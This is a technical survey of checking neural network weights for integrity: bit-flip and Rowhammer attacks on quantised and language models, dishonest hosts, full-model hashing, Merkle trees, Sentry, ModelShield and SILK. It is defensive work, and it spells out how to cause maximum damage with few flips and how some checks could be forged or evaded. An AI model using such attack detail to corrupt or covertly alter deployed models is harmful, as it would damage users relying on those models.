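# Full-model hashing and cheaper fingerprints for checking neural network integrity: cost, coverage and the detection of small weight changes

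## What an integrity check looks for and what it costs

A trained neural network consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine what it computes from an input. A model in use has integrity if it is exactly the one its owner released. To make this checkable, the owner measures something about the correct model, such as a digest of its weights or its outputs on certain inputs, and keeps the result, called the reference value, where an attacker cannot change it. Later, someone repeats the measurement on the model in use and compares the result with the reference value.

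Much of the work on integrity checks concerns edge devices, which are computers near the user, from microcontrollers to embedded GPU boards, with limited memory, speed and power. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues, 2026) lists radiation, heat and lowered supply voltage among the causes of memory corruption on these devices. It adds that edge accelerators often lack the energy and chip area for the error-correcting memory that protects servers. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) said that phones and other small devices normally have no effective integrity check. A check for this hardware has to use few resources, and most designs that do so save work by leaving something unexamined.

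### How a device stores a weight

Engineers usually train a network with floating-point numbers of 16 or 32 bits. Before putting it on a small device they often quantise it, which means rounding each weight to one of at most 256 levels that fit in a single byte. NVIDIA's *Working with Quantized Types* gives the usual reasons: a smaller memory footprint, better energy efficiency, and the chance to run on constrained edge hardware at all. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification*, written for a runtime common on phones and embedded boards, relates the stored byte to the number it stands for:

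real value = (stored integer − zero point) × scale

The zero point for weights is 0, so each real weight is its stored integer, between −127 and 127, times the scale. All the weights in a layer, or in one channel of a layer, share a scale.

The byte holds its integer in two's complement, the standard binary format for signed numbers. With the bits numbered b₀ (lowest) to b₇ (highest), the value is

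w = −128·b₇ + 64·b₆ + 32·b₅ + 16·b₄ + 8·b₃ + 4·b₂ + 2·b₁ + b₀

The weight 5 is therefore 00000101. Flipping its lowest bit gives 00000100, which is 4, and flipping its highest bit gives 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123. If the scale is 0.01, the real weight moves from 0.05 to 0.04 in the first case and to −1.23 in the second. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) attributes the larger change to the top bit carrying both the sign and the largest magnitude, so a flip there turns a very small number into a very large one of the opposite sign.

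The error formula that Bacellar and colleagues derive for bits that flip independently shows how lopsided this is. The squares of the eight possible changes (1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128) add up to (4⁸ − 1)/3 = 21,845, and the top bit contributes 16,384 of that, or 75%.

A bit flip can change a floating-point weight much more, because some of the weight's bits encode an exponent. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) gives the example of 0.5 in a 16-bit format, which becomes 32,768 when the top exponent bit flips. Even an "8-bit" model keeps some numbers in wider formats. LiteRT stores biases, the constants that a layer adds to its outputs, as 32-bit integers, so a single flip can change a bias by up to 2³¹ steps, compared with at most 128 for an 8-bit weight.

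### What a few flipped bits can do

Rowhammer is the best-known way to flip bits in somebody else's data. DRAM, the main memory of most computers, stores each bit as a charge in a cell and arranges the cells in rows. Rapid, repeated access to one row makes charge leak from the rows beside it, and some of their bits flip. Ordinary access permissions do not stop the attack because the program responsible never writes to the data that changes.

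The damage from bit flips depends on which bits flip. Rakin and colleagues flipped 100 random bits in a quantised ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 93 million bits of weights, and its accuracy on the ImageNet photo benchmark fell by 0.6%. *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) reported that 10 flips chosen by an attacker cut the accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-18 on ImageNet from about 70% to 0.18%, close to what guessing among 1,000 classes would give. Over 100 rounds of this attack, 913 of the 1,000 flips hit the top bit of a weight, and most of the weights were small negative numbers that became large positive ones, as in the worked example above but with the signs reversed.

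Random faults can do serious damage, although Li and colleagues seem right that random flipping is too weak to count as an attack. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model, with random errors at a rate of three per ten thousand bits, or well over a hundred thousand flips per trial. Most trials left the model near its normal quality, but in 26 of them (5.2%) it failed catastrophically. When the researchers replayed the faults from representative failures one at a time, they found single bits that could reproduce the collapse alone.

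### Bit-flip attacks in 2025 and 2026

Later work by Guo and colleagues makes the 2021 result look modest. They tested seven language models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, searching for a single bit flip that would push accuracy below chance. They found one in every test on 16-bit models and in 11 of 14 tests that confined the attack to 8-bit weights. In the other three, it took three to seven flips to cause the most damage. The altered weight also stayed within the normal range for its layer, so a check that only looks for outliers would miss it. However, the attacker needs full access to the model's parameters, which anyone has for an openly published model. Accuracy also mostly fell to zero on questions where random guessing would score 25% or 50%, which suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers, a failure that a user would probably notice.

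An attacker can reduce a model to chance accuracy without knowing its weights. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) attacked ten models, four of them language models. They reduced each model to chance accuracy in at least 81.5% of runs, and the successful runs on each took a median of at most 24 bit flips. These figures assume that the flips land where the attacker wants them. On a real PC with current software and memory that has a built-in Rowhammer defence, the median attack still reduced all four language models to chance accuracy.

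*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer bit flips on a discrete GPU, an NVIDIA A6000 workstation card. The attack produced only eight flips, with error-correcting code (ECC) switched off, but a single flip was enough to cut the accuracy of five image models by 56% to 80%. NVIDIA recommended enabling ECC, which stores extra bits beside the data so that the memory can repair small errors. Sims, in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, estimates that this reduces performance by roughly 10%.

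That advice held for about a year, according to Amir (2026) in *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*. *GPUThor* (2026) then reported up to 23,500 times more flips than earlier GPU attacks and concluded that ECC is an insecure mitigation on GPUs. In August 2026, OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers for research, relayed NVIDIA's revised guidance, which is to keep ECC on, restrict the GPU's access to the host's memory, and not treat ECC as complete protection. The GPUThor attack had caused flips on four workstation cards and gained root access, meaning full control of the host. An attacker with root access can overwrite the weights, the stored reference value and the program that compares them, so he no longer needs to flip bits.

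All of this evidence comes from laboratories. Sims noted that nobody had reported Rowhammer in the wild, and the recent attacks on neural networks ran on workstation cards and a PC processor. For embedded and mobile devices, Abumandour and colleagues cite earlier Rowhammer attacks that leaked data or gained privileges. Those attacks make weight corruption on such devices plausible but don't show how easy it is.

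### Kinds of change, and who makes them

A flipped bit is the smallest change an integrity check might face. The others touch far more of the model.

| Change | What differs in the stored weights | Usual effect on behaviour | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flipped bit | A single bit | Anything from none to collapse | Memory fault or outside attacker |
| Edited layer | Many weights in one place | Can stay confined to inputs the editor chose | Outside attacker or dishonest host |
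| Fine-tuning (further training) | Small shifts in many or all weights | New behaviour on the trained subject, often little elsewhere | Anyone with write access |
| Quantisation or pruning (removal of weights) | Most bytes, or many weights set to zero | Often slight | Dishonest host saving money |
| Swapped model | Everything | From slight to total | Dishonest host or outside attacker |

The amount of change in a model's file is a poor guide to the change in its behaviour. Rakin and colleagues converted full-precision image models to 8 bits without retraining, which rewrites the entire file, and saw a negligible loss of accuracy. Flipping a single bit in the right place does more harm than this conversion.

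Memory faults are accidental and not designed to evade a check. A fault may affect one bit or, as Bacellar and colleagues caution, a burst of neighbouring bits or a whole line of cells. An outside attacker will try to evade a check, but usually controls only part of the machine. The attacker may want to ruin the model, or to make it misclassify a few chosen inputs while its accuracy on everything else holds, which is much harder to notice.

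A dishonest host is a company or device owner that agrees to run a particular model for a customer but runs a smaller or more heavily compressed one because it costs less. The host controls the whole system, so it can compute the correct digest from an untouched copy on disk while answering queries with the substitute model. A check that relies on the host's word therefore proves nothing to the customer.

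### The tools

A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 turns data of any length into a short digest (32 bytes for SHA-256), and finding other data with the same digest is infeasible. A checksum is also a short digest. It takes less computation and catches most accidental changes, but it does not protect against deliberate ones. The simplest kind adds up all the weights. If one weight drops from 5 to 4 and another rises from 4 to 5, the sum stays the same and the check passes.

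A fingerprint here is a small set of signals measured from the model being checked and compared with those of the correct model. The signals may be outputs on chosen inputs, activations (the intermediate values between input and output) or the device's power draw. Other authors use the word for marks that prove ownership of a model, which is a separate subject.

If an attacker or the host controls the main system, the comparison must be protected from that system. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated part of a processor that the rest of the system cannot read or alter, and it can hold the reference value, the checking code or both. In attestation, a device proves to a remote verifier what model or software it holds, typically by having the protected hardware sign a digest with a key that never leaves that hardware.

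### The measures

The detection rate is the share of altered models that a check flags. It means little without a description of the alterations, because a check that detects every swapped model may miss every model with a single flipped bit. Some papers use a different measure. Li and colleagues, for example, report how many of the flipped bits their checksums detect, although detecting one of ten flipped bits is enough to flag a model.

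A false positive is an unaltered model that the check flags as altered. A hash of the stored bytes produces practically none. Behavioural checks do produce false positives, because the same weights can give slightly different results on different hardware. The LiteRT specification allows for implementations that are not bit-exact and provides for tests with a tolerance for each operation. A fingerprint that compares results across such devices also needs a tolerance, and it misses any change whose effect stays within that tolerance. In continuous use, even a 1% false-positive rate with hourly checks flags an unaltered model about once every four days.

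Coverage is the share of the weights, code and intermediate data that a check examines. A check that reads a random tenth of the weights has a 10% chance of catching a single flip, and about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of catching at least one of ten scattered flips. If the check always reads the same tenth and an attacker knows which, the attacker can put the flips elsewhere and the check will catch none of them. Coverage also doesn't reflect how much damage each flip can do. In the six image and speech networks that Abumandour and colleagues examined, 8-bit weights hold 90.3% to 99.8% of all parameter bits, yet a random flip did far more damage in the biases, which are stored in a wider format. A check that read every 8-bit weight but skipped the biases would cover more than 99% of the parameter bits in some of these networks and still miss the most damaging flips.

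The overhead of an integrity check is the time, storage and data traffic it adds to ordinary inference. The check may run once, when the model is loaded, or on every query. If it runs rarely, the weights can change between the check and their use. Storage is needed mainly for the reference values, and protected memory is scarce. The added traffic includes messages to a remote verifier and extra reads from the device's own memory, which also use energy.

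### Every bit, or only the bits that show

A hash detects any changed bit equally well, whether a weight changes from 5 to 4 or from 5 to −123. The chance that an accidental change leaves a 256-bit digest unchanged is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶. This suits an owner who wants exactly the released model, but the digest doesn't show whether a change is harmful. It also covers only the bytes that were hashed, so a hash of the weights alone would miss some published attacks that flip bits in the program code instead.

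A behavioural fingerprint detects only changes that alter the signal it measures. Abumandour and colleagues flipped single random bits in ResNet18 and counted the activations that shifted by more than 10%. Flips in the 8-bit weights shifted a median of 1% of activations and lowered accuracy by a median of 0 points, while flips in the high-precision numbers shifted 54% and lowered accuracy by 75 points. Judging by these medians, the flips a fingerprint would miss are mostly harmless. But the experiments also found rare damaging flips in the 8-bit weights, and these were not reliably the ones that shifted the most activations. An attack that targets a few chosen inputs is even harder to detect, because the fingerprint's test inputs may never trigger the changed behaviour.

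A full-model hash reads every weight, so it avoids the risk of missing a change in weights that a partial check would skip. Each check reads about 12 megabytes for ResNet-18 and 8 gigabytes for a language model with 8 billion one-byte weights.

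## Hashing the whole model when it is loaded

Loading a model means copying its weights from storage into working memory. This is a convenient time for an integrity check, because the program has to read every weight anyway. The program hashes the file as it reads and starts the model only if the digest matches the owner's reference value.

SHA-256 works through the file in blocks of 64 bytes. It starts from a fixed 256-bit value and mixes in each block in turn, producing a new 256-bit value each time. The last value is the digest. Each step starts from the previous result, so a change anywhere in the file carries through to the digest. A 12 MB ResNet-18 takes 187,500 steps, and a 4 GB language model takes 62.5 million. The program only has to hold the running value and the current block, so even a microcontroller can hash a file much larger than its memory.

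### What a match proves

An attacker who wants to replace a released model without detection needs a second file with the same digest. Resistance to this attack is called second-preimage resistance. For a short file, the best general attack on SHA-256 tries about 2²⁵⁶ candidates. A known shortcut for long files lowers this to about 2²³⁸ for a 12 MB model and 2²³⁰ for a 4 GB one. A machine trying a trillion trillion candidates per second would still need more than 10³⁷ years for the 4 GB model.

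An attacker's task is easier if he also makes the original model. He can then look for any two files that share a digest, get the harmless one approved, and deliver the other. This is a collision attack, and against SHA-256 it takes about 2¹²⁸ hash computations, which is still infeasible. This figure applies when a customer or auditor approves a model from a supplier they don't fully trust.

For practical purposes, a match proves that the device has read exactly the bytes from which the owner computed the digest, but not that the model was sound to begin with. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) mentions an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's internal models. If someone like that alters a model before the company computes its digest, the sabotaged version becomes the reference and passes every later check.

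### Where the reference value comes from

A digest on a download page offers little protection if an attacker who can replace the model can also replace the digest. Owners therefore sign the digest with a private key. Anyone can verify the digital signature with the matching public key, but forging it requires the private key.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a standard format for signing models, described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). The owner lists every file in the model with its hash and signs the list, called a manifest. The list can include configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a language model reads. The signature is in a separate file, so the owner doesn't have to alter the model to sign it.

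Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) describes how a user verifies such a model:

1. Check that the signature is valid and comes from an identity the user trusts.
2. Take the expected hashes from the signed manifest.
3. Compute the hash of each file on disk.
4. Compare each result with the manifest, and accept the model only if all of them match.

A user who needs only some of the files can verify just those. This helps when a download site offers the same weights in several formats.

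The owner can sign the model with a long-lived key, but anyone who steals the key can sign malicious models. With Sigstore, an open-source signing project, the signer instead gets a certificate tied to the identity of a developer or workflow. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore also records each signature in a public log, so a company that monitors the log can spot a model that a rogue insider has signed in its name.

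A signature on the original 16-bit model does not cover the 8-bit or 4-bit version that an edge device runs, because quantisation rewrites most of the file. Whoever quantises the model has to sign the result, as the Coalition for Secure AI requires for any altered model. Old releases also keep their valid signatures, so an attacker can make a device load an outdated model with known faults unless the device also checks the version.

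NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. The signatures protect only those users whose software verifies them.

### Merkle trees

SHA-256 must process a file in order from beginning to end, so a processor cannot split the hashing of one file among several cores. A Merkle tree removes this restriction by dividing the model into blocks that can be hashed separately. The program then joins the blocks' digests in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this with the resulting digests until only one, the root, remains.

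With four blocks A, B, C and D, the calculation is:

root = H( H( H(A), H(B) ), H( H(C), H(D) ) )

Here H is the hash function, and H(x, y) is the hash of x and y joined together. A change in C alters H(C), then the digest of the pair C and D, then the root. Two different models of the same size can have the same root only if H has a collision somewhere in the tree, so splitting the work does not reduce security.

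Sigstore's early benchmarks show roughly how much time splitting the file can save, although they used a simpler scheme that hashes 1 GB pieces and lists the results. Verifying Falcon-7B, a 14 GB language model, took 11.8 seconds without splitting and 1.8 seconds with the pieces spread over 48 virtual processors. On a machine with two virtual processors and 4 GB of memory, both methods took about two minutes, or roughly 115 MB/s. Storage was probably the bottleneck there, since the file was too large to fit in memory. The bigger machine had 200 GB of memory and could have kept the file there after signing it. Sigstore ran each test once, so small differences between the figures mean little.

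A tree also lets the owner update the reference value after a known change without rehashing the whole model. A 4 GB model cut into blocks of 8,192 bytes has about 488,000 blocks and 19 levels of pairing. If the owner changes one block, a program that has kept the other digests needs to hash only that block and 19 pairs of digests, which is less than 10 KB of data. A device can check a single block in the same way if it has the 19 neighbouring digests, which total 608 bytes. Only the 32-byte root has to be in protected storage, because the device can check every other digest against it.

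This saving does not apply when checking for tampering. The stored digests record what the blocks used to contain, so if nobody knows which block an attacker has changed, the device has to read and hash all of them again.

### Sentry: hashing on the GPU

Large models usually run on a GPU, and some servers copy them from storage straight into GPU memory without going through the main processor. Hashing on the main processor would require routing the data through it. Sentry, a system that Gan and Ghodsi built at Purdue University, instead hashes the weights in GPU memory as soon as they arrive. It can build a Merkle tree with the cryptographic hashes SHA-256, BLAKE2b or SHA-3.

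A GPU runs thousands of small tasks, called threads, at the same time. In Sentry, each thread hashes one block of 8,192 bytes into a digest. Groups of up to 512 threads then each combine as many as 1,024 digests into one, using fast memory close to the processor before writing to the slower main GPU memory. For GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters that occupies 8.6 GB in these tests, three rounds reduce about a million digests to one root.

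The weights don't lie in one continuous stretch of GPU memory. PyTorch, the software that loads them, keeps each layer in one piece but puts the layers wherever it finds room. Gan and Ghodsi tried three ways of dealing with this:

| Layout | How it works | Extra memory, ResNet152 (270 MB) | Extra memory, GPT2-XL (8,623 MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalesced | Copies all layers into one continuous stretch, then hashes that | 270 MB | 8,623 MB |
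| Per-layer | Builds a tree for each layer, then combines the roots | 2 MB | 54 MB |
| In-place | Uses a lookup table to send each thread to its block, wherever it lies | 4 MB | 54 MB |

The coalesced layout needs room for a second copy of the model, which rules it out on most edge devices. The in-place layout was the fastest in most tests. The per-layer layout was usually the slowest, especially for ResNet152, whose weights are split into 932 separate pieces. However, it produces a digest for every layer, so an owner who has fine-tuned part of a model can show that the remaining layers are unchanged.

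The layouts divide the weights into blocks at different points, so the same model will usually have a different digest under each layout. The signer and verifier must agree on the hash, the layout and the block size. They must also agree on how the weights are stored, because a program that converts 16-bit weights to 32 bits during loading has different bytes in memory from those in the file.

#### Lattice hashing

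Sentry also offers a lattice hash, which adds digests together instead of hashing them in pairs. It hashes each block along with the block's position, splits the 64-byte result into 32 numbers of 16 bits, and adds these to the running totals for the blocks so far:

total = h(1, M₁) + h(2, M₂) + … + h(k, Mₖ), with each of the 32 numbers taken modulo 2¹⁶

Mᵢ is the i-th block, and "modulo 2¹⁶" means that the program keeps only the lowest 16 bits. Including the position prevents an attacker from swapping two blocks without changing the total. To update the digest after a known change, the program subtracts the old block's contribution and adds the new block's, so it doesn't need to maintain a tree.

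The order of addition doesn't matter, so Sentry can add up the hashes of the small layers while it is still hashing the large ones. This made the per-layer version 5% to 41% faster. The same property suits datasets, because training programs shuffle them and owners extend them one record at a time.

However, a sum is easier to attack than a tree. Someone who can rewrite the whole file can prepare many variants of each block, for instance by changing the lowest bits of its weights, and then search for a combination that adds up to the reference value. More blocks give more combinations to choose from. The generalised birthday attack is an efficient way to do this search. Its standard running-time formula gives roughly 2⁴⁷ steps for a 64-byte sum over 32,768 blocks, about the size of ResNet152, and the attack would also need terabytes of memory. That computation is large but feasible, unlike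 an attack on a SHA-256 tree. This is an estimate from a general formula, not a demonstrated attack on Sentry, but it seems reason enough to use the tree for checking models.

#### Measured speeds

Gan and Ghodsi ran Sentry on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 workstation card and compared it with Sigstore-style hashing on a 64-core AMD processor. The in-place Merkle tree was between 11 and 269 times faster than hashing on the processor, and the in-place lattice hash was up to 500 times faster than a processor version they wrote themselves. SHA-256 sped up less than the other hashes, by at most 30 times on this card, because modern processors have special instructions for it.

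These ratios somewhat overstate the GPU's advantage. The CPU hashed each file sequentially, using only one of its 64 cores at a time. Sigstore's tests with Falcon-7B showed that splitting a file can make verification more than six times faster without a GPU. Some of Sentry's advantage therefore comes from parallel hashing, which a multicore CPU can also do.

The absolute times are short. Hashing GPT2-XL took the CPU up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash. The GPU's largest speedup, 269 times, was for this model with SHA-3, so it took no more than about 0.1 seconds, or around 11 milliseconds per gigabyte (89 GB/s). Signing the result on the GPU took another 9 milliseconds for a single digest, and up to 38 milliseconds when Sentry included a digest for every layer.

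Memory bandwidth limits how much faster this can get. The A6000 can read 768 GB/s from its own memory, so it needs at least 1.3 milliseconds to read a gigabyte, whatever the hash. Hashing a gigabyte in less than a millisecond would require more than 1 TB/s. Data-centre GPUs such as NVIDIA's H100 can read about 3 TB/s, and newer ones read faster, but to reach 1 TB/s they would also have to hash more than ten times as fast as Sentry did here. A figure of less than a millisecond per gigabyte, quoted without a timed run, was probably calculated from bandwidth alone.

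Gan and Ghodsi also ran Sentry on three data-centre cards and got identical digests on all of them. They did not test an embedded GPU, so their measurements do not show how Sentry would perform on edge hardware.

### Hashing time on edge hardware

For a small device, a simple formula gives a good first estimate:

hashing time = model size / hashing throughput

SHA-256 runs much faster on processors that have instructions for it. In *meh-ssl*, a set of results that a user uploaded to OpenBenchmarking, a RockPro64 board with an ARM Cortex-A72 processor hashed 1,227 MB/s with SHA-256 and 512 MB/s with SHA-512, a related hash for which the processor has no instructions. The SHA-256 figure may combine several cores, in which case a program that hashes one file on one core would be slower.

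The Raspberry Pi 3A+ is a cheaper board whose processor lacks these instructions. eBACS, a long-running project to benchmark cryptographic software, measured 24,462 processor cycles to hash one test message on this board (*Test results for aarch64, pi3aplus, crypto_hash/sha256*, 2024). If the message was 1,536 bytes long, that is about 16 cycles per byte, or 88 MB/s at the board's 1.4 GHz.

Microcontrollers are slower still. Assuming roughly 50 cycles per byte in plain software, a 100 MHz microcontroller hashes 2 MB/s. Some microcontrollers have a dedicated hashing circuit and are much faster.

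The table applies the formula to an 8-bit ResNet-18 and to a language model with 8 billion 4-bit weights. For comparison, it also gives the time to read each model from storage, assuming typical speeds for a memory card and for the flash memory built into many boards.

| Task | Speed | ResNet-18 (12 MB) | Language model (4 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 on RockPro64 (measured) | 1,227 MB/s | 10 ms | 3.3 s |
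| SHA-256 on Raspberry Pi 3A+ (measured cycles, assumed message length) | 88 MB/s | 0.14 s | 45 s |
| SHA-256 on a 100 MHz microcontroller (assumed) | 2 MB/s | 6 s | 33 min |
| Reading from built-in flash (assumed) | 300 MB/s | 40 ms | 13 s |
| Reading from a memory card (assumed) | 100 MB/s | 0.12 s | 40 s |

If a program reads the whole file before hashing it, the total time is the reading time plus the hashing time. If it hashes each piece while reading the next, the total is only about as long as the slower task. On the RockPro64, hashing is faster than reading from either kind of storage, so the check adds almost nothing to the 13 seconds or more that the language model takes to load. With the Raspberry Pi's hashing speed and built-in flash, the check would add about 32 seconds.

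Some of these combinations are only hypothetical. The Raspberry Pi 3A+ could hash the language model, but its 512 MB of memory is too small to hold it, and few microcontrollers could store even ResNet-18. A microcontroller is more likely to run a network of a few hundred kilobytes, and hashing 250 KB at 2 MB/s takes an eighth of a second.

On devices without SHA-256 instructions, a different hash may save time. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) notes that the model-signing software also supports BLAKE2, a hash designed to run quickly in ordinary software.

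On most edge devices, hashing a model once, when it is loaded, adds negligible overhead. The main exception is a large model on a processor without hashing instructions.

### Changes after the check

A hash describes the model as it was when the program computed the hash. Security engineers call the delay before the model is used a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, and an attacker can exploit it in two places.

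The first gap is between verifying the file and loading it. If a program hashes the file on disk and then reopens it to load the weights, an attacker can swap the file in between. The Coalition for Secure AI advises users to verify a model immediately before loading it, which shortens this gap. A program closes the gap if it reads the file into memory once, then hashes and runs that same copy. Sentry does this on the GPU.

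The second gap is much longer, because a model on a camera or a server may stay in memory for weeks after it loads. A check at loading cannot detect changes made during that time. Gan and Ghodsi designed Sentry to catch tampering on the download site, in transit or on the user's disk, but only until the model reaches GPU memory. Rowhammer attacks flip bits after that point. Lin and colleagues produced their GPU bit flips on an A6000, the same type of card Gan and Ghodsi used to time Sentry. A model on that card could therefore pass Sentry's check and lose most of its accuracy afterwards.

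To detect the damage, the program has to hash the weights in working memory, because the copy on disk is still correct. If it rearranged the weights while loading them, it also needs a new reference value for that arrangement, which it can compute right after the first check and keep in protected storage.

At the RockPro64's speed, repeating the hash every hour would take 10 milliseconds each time for ResNet-18 and 3.3 seconds, or about 0.1% of the hour, for the language model. But a bit that flips at a random moment would go unnoticed for half an hour on average, and an attacker with write access who knows the schedule could restore the original weights just before each check. To close this gap, the device would have to check the weights every time it uses them. A language model uses nearly all its weights for every word or part of a word it generates, so computing a full SHA-256 hash each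 time would add 3.3 seconds to each of these steps on the RockPro64.

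## Authenticating every weight while the model runs: ModelShield and SILK

SHA-256 is too slow on most hardware to run every time a device uses the weights, so designers have either sped up the hash or built the check into the path between memory and processor.

### ModelShield: a hash after every inference

*ModelShield* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2021) takes the first approach. It runs on a GPU as an add-on to PyTorch. The owner hashes each layer in advance and stores the hashes next to the weights. After each inference, ModelShield hashes every layer again and releases the output only if all the hashes match the stored ones. If any hash differs, it can reload the correct weights.

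Checking after inference makes sense because flipped bits normally stay flipped, so the check can catch a bit that flipped during the calculation. A check beforehand would miss it.

They tested the software on a desktop PC with an NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti, a gaming card, running 8-bit image classifiers on one image at a time. Checking VGG-11 with SHA-256 took 164 ms, while inference took 21 ms. The paper's warning that real-time hashing can slow inference by up to seven times comes from this result.

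SHA-256 is slow here because it has to process the weights in a layer in order. The GPU can hash several layers at once, but it hashes each layer on a single thread, which is slow. The largest layer therefore determines the total time. In VGG-11 that layer has 2.36 million weights. Assuming one byte per weight, the thread hashed about 14 MB/s, well below the estimate of 88 MB/s for a Raspberry Pi 3A+.

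The first optimisation replaces SHA-256 with xxHash, a fast hash with a 64-bit output and no claim to cryptographic security. The second is a small hash tree, a two-level relative of the Merkle tree. It splits each layer into chunks, hashes them on separate threads, and then hashes the results together. If a layer has n blocks, each block takes time t and there are c chunks, the total time is:

(n/c − 1)·t + (c − 1)·t

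More chunks shorten the first stage but lengthen the second, and the total is smallest when the number of chunks is the square root of the number of blocks. VGG-11's largest layer, for example, has 36,864 blocks of 64 bytes. Splitting them into 192 chunks of 192 blocks reduces the sequential steps on the GPU from 36,863 to 382. In the tests, the tree made the xxHash check 60 times faster for VGG-11.

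| Model | Inference | Check with SHA-256 | Check with xxHash | Check with xxHash and tree | Final overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 17.10 ms | 28.72 ms | 0.92 ms | 0.02 ms | 0.1% |
| MobileNetV2 | 19.51 ms | 74.29 ms | 12.52 ms | 0.19 ms | 1.0% |
| VGG-11 | 21.03 ms | 164.20 ms | 22.12 ms | 0.37 ms | 1.8% |

The paper prints 0.10% for MobileNetV2, but its own times give 1.0%. The claim of less than 2% holds either way.

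### What the faster check gives up

Neither optimisation reduces coverage, because the program still reads every weight. An accidental change has about a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of leaving a layer's hash unchanged. However, the paper describes hashing only the weights, so a user would have to also hash the biases and other high-precision numbers, where random bit flips do the most damage.

ModelShield does not protect against deliberate changes by a dishonest host or an attacker with root access. Anyone who can write to the device's memory can alter the weights, compute the new xxHash and store it over the old one. Moving the reference values to protected memory would not fully solve this, because an attacker could still construct different weights with the same hash.

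Guo and colleagues designed ModelShield for a weaker attacker, who can only flip bits with Rowhammer. They argue that this attacker can't change the stored hash to match the altered weights, because all the cells in one memory row flip in the same direction, either 1 to 0 or 0 to 1. Changing a hash to a particular new value normally takes flips in both directions. They put the attacker's chance of success at 1 in 2¹²⁷ for SHA-256.

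This argument is much weaker for a 64-bit hash. Each bit of the old hash and the matching bit of the new one form one of four equally likely pairs, and only one of those pairs needs a flip in the impossible direction. The chance that none of the 64 bits needs such a flip is (3/4)⁶⁴, or about 1 in 100 million. An attacker who knows the weights can try 100 million sets of damaging flips on his own computer and pick one that works. He would then have to flip about 21 particular bits within eight bytes of memory. *BITSHIELD* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses a survey of 40 memory modules in which even the worst had about 65 flippable bits per million. The scarcity of flippable bits is therefore a better reason to trust ModelShield against Rowhammer than the direction of the flips.

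ModelShield also reads all the weights a second time. This adds little time for a small image classifier, and one check can cover many images processed together. It adds far more for a language model that answers one user at a time, because the model's speed depends largely on how long it takes to read the weights. A second full read for each token could nearly double the generation time, however fast the hash is. To avoid this, the hardware has to check the weights during the read that inference already needs.

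### Message authentication codes and the choice of block size

Checks built into the memory path usually rely on a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag computed from the data and a secret key. Without the key, an attacker can't work out the correct tag for altered data, so only the key needs protection and the tags can sit in ordinary memory beside the weights. The tag should also depend on each block's position and, for data that changes, its version. Otherwise an attacker could swap two blocks along with their tags, or put back an old block with its old tag.

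Encryption alone does not detect changes to the weights. *Tessera* (2026), a design for edge accelerators, encrypts weights in memory but does not authenticate them, so an attacker who flips bits in the encrypted data can corrupt the decrypted weights undetected. The proposed remedy is a MAC for each piece of data the chip fetches.

The designer of such a system has to decide how much data each tag covers. With a 16-byte tag for every 64 bytes, a 4 GB language model needs another 1 GB of tags, which the chip also has to read. With one such tag per 8,192 bytes, the tags take up only 8 MB. But the chip can't verify a block until all of it has arrived. At 4 bytes per clock cycle, this takes 16 cycles for a 64-byte block and 2,048 cycles for an 8,192-byte block. In the meantime, the chip must either store the data and wait, or start computing with weights that may be wrong.

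Accelerators process a layer in pieces called tiles, and neighbouring tiles can overlap. If a block straddles the edge of an overlap, the chip may have to read and verify it more than once. To avoid this, *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) sets the block size to the greatest common divisor of the sizes of a tile's overlapping and non-overlapping parts. For example, if two rows overlap and six don't, blocks of two rows fit both parts exactly.

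### SILK: checks inside the weights

*SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hardware design for chips that run language models with low-precision weights. The design avoids most of the separate tags by hiding short checks in the weights themselves. It assumes the chip is trustworthy but that an attacker may read, change, reorder or replay anything in external memory.

SILK divides 4-bit weights into units of 512 weights, or 256 bytes. It stores the check in the lowest bit of each weight, because changing that bit affects the model least. For each unit, a keyed calculation based on Ascon, a cryptographic standard for small devices, produces a 36-bit target. Each target bit must equal the parity of a secret selection of the unit's lowest bits, meaning whether the selection contains an odd or even number of 1s.

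Before release, the owner's software flips some of the lowest bits until all 36 parities match. Since 512 bits have to satisfy only 36 conditions, around 2⁴⁷⁶ combinations work. The software searches for a good one among the 96 bits whose flipping would harm the model least.

Embedding a check changes the data it is meant to protect. SILK avoids this problem by leaving a unit's lowest bits out of its own target and including them in the calculation for the next unit. If an attacker changes a weight from 5 to 4, this flips a lowest bit, which changes about half of the unit's 36 parities. It also changes the target for every later unit in the same segment, a run of 32 units with a full 128-bit tag at the end.

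#### Early confirmation and delayed writes

A circuit between the memory and the processor checks the weights as they stream in. It gives them more freedom as the evidence accumulates:

1. When a unit passes its own check, it waits in a small buffer.
2. When the next unit also passes, the chip may compute with the first one. A stricter setting waits for two or four more units.
3. When the tag for the whole segment passes, results that depend on those weights may leave the chip.

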